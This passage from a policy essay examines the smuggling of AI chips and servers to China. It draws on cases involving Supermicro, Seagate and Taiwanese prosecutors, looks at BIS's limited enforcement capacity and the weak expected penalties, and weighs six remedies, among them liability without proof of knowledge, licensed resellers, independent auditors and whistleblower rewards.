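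Seagate's penalty was more than twice the profit that BIS estimated it had made on the drives, but BIS may not discover every sale.

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that Supermicro sent servers and parts to Iran without licences six times between 2001 and 2003, through a distributor in Dubai. BIS alleged that Supermicro's senior director of strategic sales knew about the embargo or had reason to. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty and paid $454,727, less than the price of two AI servers today: a $150,000 criminal fine, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury.

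Supermicro cooperated and set up an export control programme before prosecutors brought the charges. According to the sentencing memo, the fines were "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes." By 2024 Supermicro had a compliance team that could and did pause shipments, but the people charged in the 2026 indictment allegedly got around it. News of other arrests doesn't seem to have deterred them either. According to the indictment, in August 2025 a broker sent the co-founder, Wally Liaw, a Justice Department press release about chip smuggling arrests, and Liaw replied with a string of sobbing-face emojis and kept working on the scheme.

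### The chance of getting caught

*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former White House official, cites an estimate that smugglers had taken 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. This unit converts every chip into the number of H100s that could do the same work. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up about $974 million of goods and payments in four American smuggling cases.

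One defendant allegedly paid about $281,000 per server. At that price, $974 million buys about 3,460 eight-chip servers:

3,460 × 8 ≈ 27,700 chips

27,700 ÷ 660,000 ≈ 4%

That total includes only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that allegedly left for China in the spring of 2025. If all $2.5 billion worth went to China, the share rises to about 13%. Both figures are crude. Each Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100, which would raise the shares somewhat, and the smuggling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Still, these numbers hardly suggest a risk high enough to deter a determined smuggler.

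BIS has few people to raise that risk. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was about $235 million, up from $191 million. Nvidia alone took in about $216 billion in its own fiscal 2026, more than 900 times as much. BIS had somewhat under 600 staff going into 2025, and only 11 export control officers abroad in 2024. The US exports about $2 trillion of goods a year, though most of them need no licence. In mid-2025 Reuters reported that the officers' posts in China were vacant and that the acting head of export enforcement was retiring. By April 2026 staff turnover had reached nearly 20% and BIS was processing about a quarter fewer licences, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

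In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), current and former officials accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of interfering with smuggling investigations. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes CBS as reporting that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that staff began taking cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesperson calls the claims "completely false", according to Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026).

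Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report, based on anonymous accounts, that Commerce handed its Megaspeed inquiry to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators. He reportedly said in the email that the head of BIS had given him permission. People familiar with the matter said the transfer was meant to protect the case.

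### What ignoring a warning is worth

A server maker might notice something odd about the Lisbon company and have to decide whether to look further. This example assumes the worst case, in which the servers will go to China.

| Figure | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if it ships | $1.4 million | 10% of $14 million |
| Penalty if BIS makes it pay | $28 million | The civil maximum, twice the value |
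| Chance that the authorities discover the diversion | 10% | Between the 4% and 13% above |
| Chance that they then penalise the seller | 10% | A guess, and probably a generous one |

$28 million × 0.10 × 0.10 = $280,000

On these assumptions, the server maker is about $1.1 million better off, on average, if it doesn't check. A settlement at Seagate's multiple would be $3.8 million, which makes the expected penalty $38,000. The maximum fine would cancel out the profit, on average, only if the overall chance of paying it rose from 1% to 5%.

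The arithmetic leaves out the damage a scandal can do to a company. Supermicro's shares fell 33% in a day after the March 2026 indictment, which didn't name the company or accuse it of anything. Owners have good reason to fear such a loss. A manager approving one order has less reason to, because a scandal may never come, or may come after he has left. Most managers would refuse an order they knew was bound for China, whatever the arithmetic. The arithmetic matters more when they only have doubts about an order and nobody is required to find out where it is going.

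### Whom prosecutors charge

Most defendants in these cases are individuals, who risk far more than their employers do. Dennis counts eleven people charged in the United States since November 2025, excluding some cases that the government includes in its total of seventeen. Fortune (2025) reported that four people accused of running a Florida front company that posed as an estate agent faced up to 20 years in prison for evading export controls, 10 for smuggling and 20 for each count of money laundering.

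In the newest American case, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a small reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with papers that named acceptable end users. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. Shipping companies are normally paid for moving goods, so a supplier that knew who was paying EarthMade would have had an obvious reason to ask why.

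Companies sometimes face charges. Cadence pleaded guilty, Singapore has charged four companies in the Aperia case, and Hao Global, a Texas shell company, pleaded guilty along with its owner in October 2025. But by early December 2026, no American prosecutor had charged a large server maker or a chip designer over diverted AI chips.

#### Nine people in Taiwan

In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. Prosecutors said that 74 of the 130 servers involved reached China and that officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border, according to AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). Reports of 130 diverted servers therefore overstate the case a little. Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports. The ninth allegedly helped siphon money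 from a distributor, according to Taipei Times (2026).

This time the sellers' rules did call for the right check. Orders of more than eight high-end servers required an on-site inspection, according to a document from the prosecutors' office cited in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). TNW reports that an Nvidia manager, identified only as Chang, and a Supermicro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data centre and hid the fact that the supposed end user, Flying Tiger, had never leased enough space there. Chang then reported the inspection as complete. (He is not the Chang in the American indictment.)

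Prosecutors put the illicit proceeds at $21.2 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). That is about $286,000 for each server that reached China, or $2.65 million for each of the eight defendants if split equally. They are seeking sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants.

The charges help explain why no company is being prosecuted. Breaking American export restrictions isn't a crime in Taiwan, AFP notes, so the prosecutors had to use other laws, including breach of trust, which is an offence against one's own employer. Taipei Times reports that the prosecutors credit Nvidia and Supermicro with "rigorous internal control procedures". Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees. Both companies may well be victims. But requiring an inspection does little if the people arranging it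 can profit from the sale.

### Criticism of Nvidia's checks

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, October 2026) reported that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Nvidia's general defence is that diversion is hard, its partners police themselves and no single company can stop smuggling. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang telling reporters in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. He also said that buyers want to keep getting Nvidia's products, "and so they monitor themselves very carefully."

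The argument that these systems are too heavy to smuggle looks weaker now that a 72-chip rack has turned up in Shanghai. The claim about self-monitoring was doubtful from the start. In December 2024 Reuters relayed a report that Nvidia, under pressure from the Commerce Department, had asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in South-East Asia. Five people involved in smuggling said they had got past Supermicro's inspections, and some smugglers had altered the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems.

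In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's critics in the Senate argue that its responsibilities under the EAR "cannot be waived or outsourced". Another letter, from June 2026, cites the short seller Culper Research, which alleges that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 through diversion and intermediaries. Culper makes money if Nvidia's shares fall, so its figure needs independent support. But if the true share were even a quarter of that, strict checks would cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales.

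### Six ways to change the incentives

#### Liability without proof of knowledge

BIS could penalize a seller whenever its servers end up in China, even if the seller didn't know they would. Licence requirements that depend only on the goods and the destination already work that way. In the arithmetic above, the seller would pay every time the authorities discovered a diversion, instead of one time in ten, and the expected penalty would rise to $2.8 million, twice the profit. The seller would then pay for inspections and tracking without BIS specifying how to do them.

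Even a careful seller that fell for a good forgery would owe up to $28 million on an order that earned it $1.4 million. Small distributors would probably deal only with customers they had known for years, which would shut out honest new companies. A seller that discovered a diversion would also have a strong reason to hide it. A fixed charge per missing server, with most of it waived for sellers that report the loss themselves, would avoid the worst of these problems.

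No form of liability would apply to sales that the government has approved. Appel (2026) reports in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* that, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to China's military after the Commerce Department approved the sales.

#### Licensed resellers

The United States licenses gun dealers and can revoke their licences, and it could do the same for resellers of advanced chips. Hao Global bought thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, according to The Wire China, though a US attorney said the company had "virtually no assets or resources". It would have struggled to get a licence that required even modest capital and premises. The Wire China quotes the policy analyst Lennart Heim asking how many more schemes like this there are.

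Licensing would be less effective against established companies. The accused in Taiwan include staff of Albatron, a listed reseller that would presumably have qualified for a licence. BIS is also short of staff to process the licences it already handles, and American officials can't easily inspect a dealer in Johor. Nvidia's list of approved Asian customers is already a private version of licensing, though Nvidia decides who is on it and customers can't appeal to a regulator.

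#### Auditors whom the seller doesn't pay

The Taiwanese case is a good argument for outside auditors, because the people who allegedly staged the inspection worked for the two companies relying on it. A 0.5% levy on the Lisbon order would raise $70,000, enough for several visits by an auditor BIS picks. The factory audits in Gujarat suggest that auditors report more honestly when they are paid centrally and assigned at random.

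Outside inspectors can still be fooled, and a BIS officer faced a warehouse of alleged replicas in December 2025. They would also need foreign buyers' permission to enter, and most buyers would worry about showing their data centres to a stranger chosen in Washington. The levy should pay for someone to switch the machines on, because otherwise it will only fund more signed lists.

#### Rewards for whistleblowers

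In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed that people who report chip smuggling receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays rewards on that scale for reports of securities fraud. A $28 million fine would bring a reward of $2.8 million to $8.4 million, more than each person's share if the alleged Taiwanese proceeds were split equally.

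Smuggling at this scale takes many people. One of the accused in the Supermicro case allegedly planned for about 100 people to set out the replica servers, and any of them could have reported the scheme to BIS. Anonymous tips had already started two of the investigations without any promise of money.

A share of the fine is worth nothing, however, if the culprit is a foreign shell company with no assets, so BIS would need a fund to pay for tips that stop a shipment but bring in no fine. Rewards also attract false tips, which take staff time to sort out. And if the case stalls inside the Commerce Department, the informant has taken a risk for nothing. Even so, this option seems the best value of the six, since insiders know things that no document in the seller's file will show.

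#### Deposits returned after inspection

A buyer could pay a deposit with its order and get it back once an inspector had seen the servers running. Nobody would have to prove what the buyer intended. The trouble is the size. To wipe out a profit of $286,000 a server, the deposit on 40 servers would have to be:

40 × $286,000 ≈ $11.4 million

At 8% interest, a deposit that large would cost an honest buyer about $900,000 over a year, or 6.5% of the order. A large cloud company could afford this, but a start-up couldn't. A smaller deposit would be easier on honest buyers, but a smuggler could treat it as a business expense. The buyer could also divert the servers once the deposit was returned, unless the seller returned it in instalments over several years. Deposits may suit a few large orders from new customers, but not the whole trade.

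#### Duties on the chip designer

The last proposal starts with the chipmaker. Nvidia would make nearly five times as much on the Lisbon order as the server maker, and it can threaten to cut off any partner's supply. Its review of Asian customers removed more than half of them within a few months, which no single server maker could have done. The Chip Security Act would put technical requirements on chipmakers for much the same reason.

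One precedent is a January 2025 BIS rule that gave chip factories the main job of collecting information about the companies ordering chips, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. This approach works best when everyone has to go through a single company.

A chip designer knows less about sales further down the supply chain, and Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was 50,000 short. Nvidia also competes with some of the server makers whose customers it would be judging. If the whole duty to check customers moved to Nvidia, a server maker that noticed an odd address would have less reason to mention it. Adding a duty for Nvidia while keeping its partners' duties would be safer.

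### Would buyers go to foreign suppliers?

Chip companies warn that heavy duties to check customers will drive those customers to rivals abroad. Nvidia's share of the market for AI servers in China did fall, from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers had 41%, according to Mills. But that fall came after outright bans on Nvidia's best chips and Beijing's campaign for self-reliance, so it is little evidence of whether a Portuguese company would switch to Huawei because a server maker asked to see its lease.

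Huawei couldn't supply many such customers. Feith, who argues for stricter controls, cites an estimate that it will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million or so from American companies. Chinese AI companies complain that they can't get enough chips. Huawei's output will grow, so the industry's warning may carry more weight in a few years, and it already carries some with governments that dislike American inspectors.

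For now, a buyer who resents the questions will probably try another seller of Nvidia's chips. A server maker in California that insists on an inspection can lose an order from Lisbon to a competitor in Taiwan that doesn't, even though the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) bind them both. This is a reason to give every seller the same duties at the same time. A company that adopts them alone bears the whole cost, and the servers may still end up in Shenzhen.
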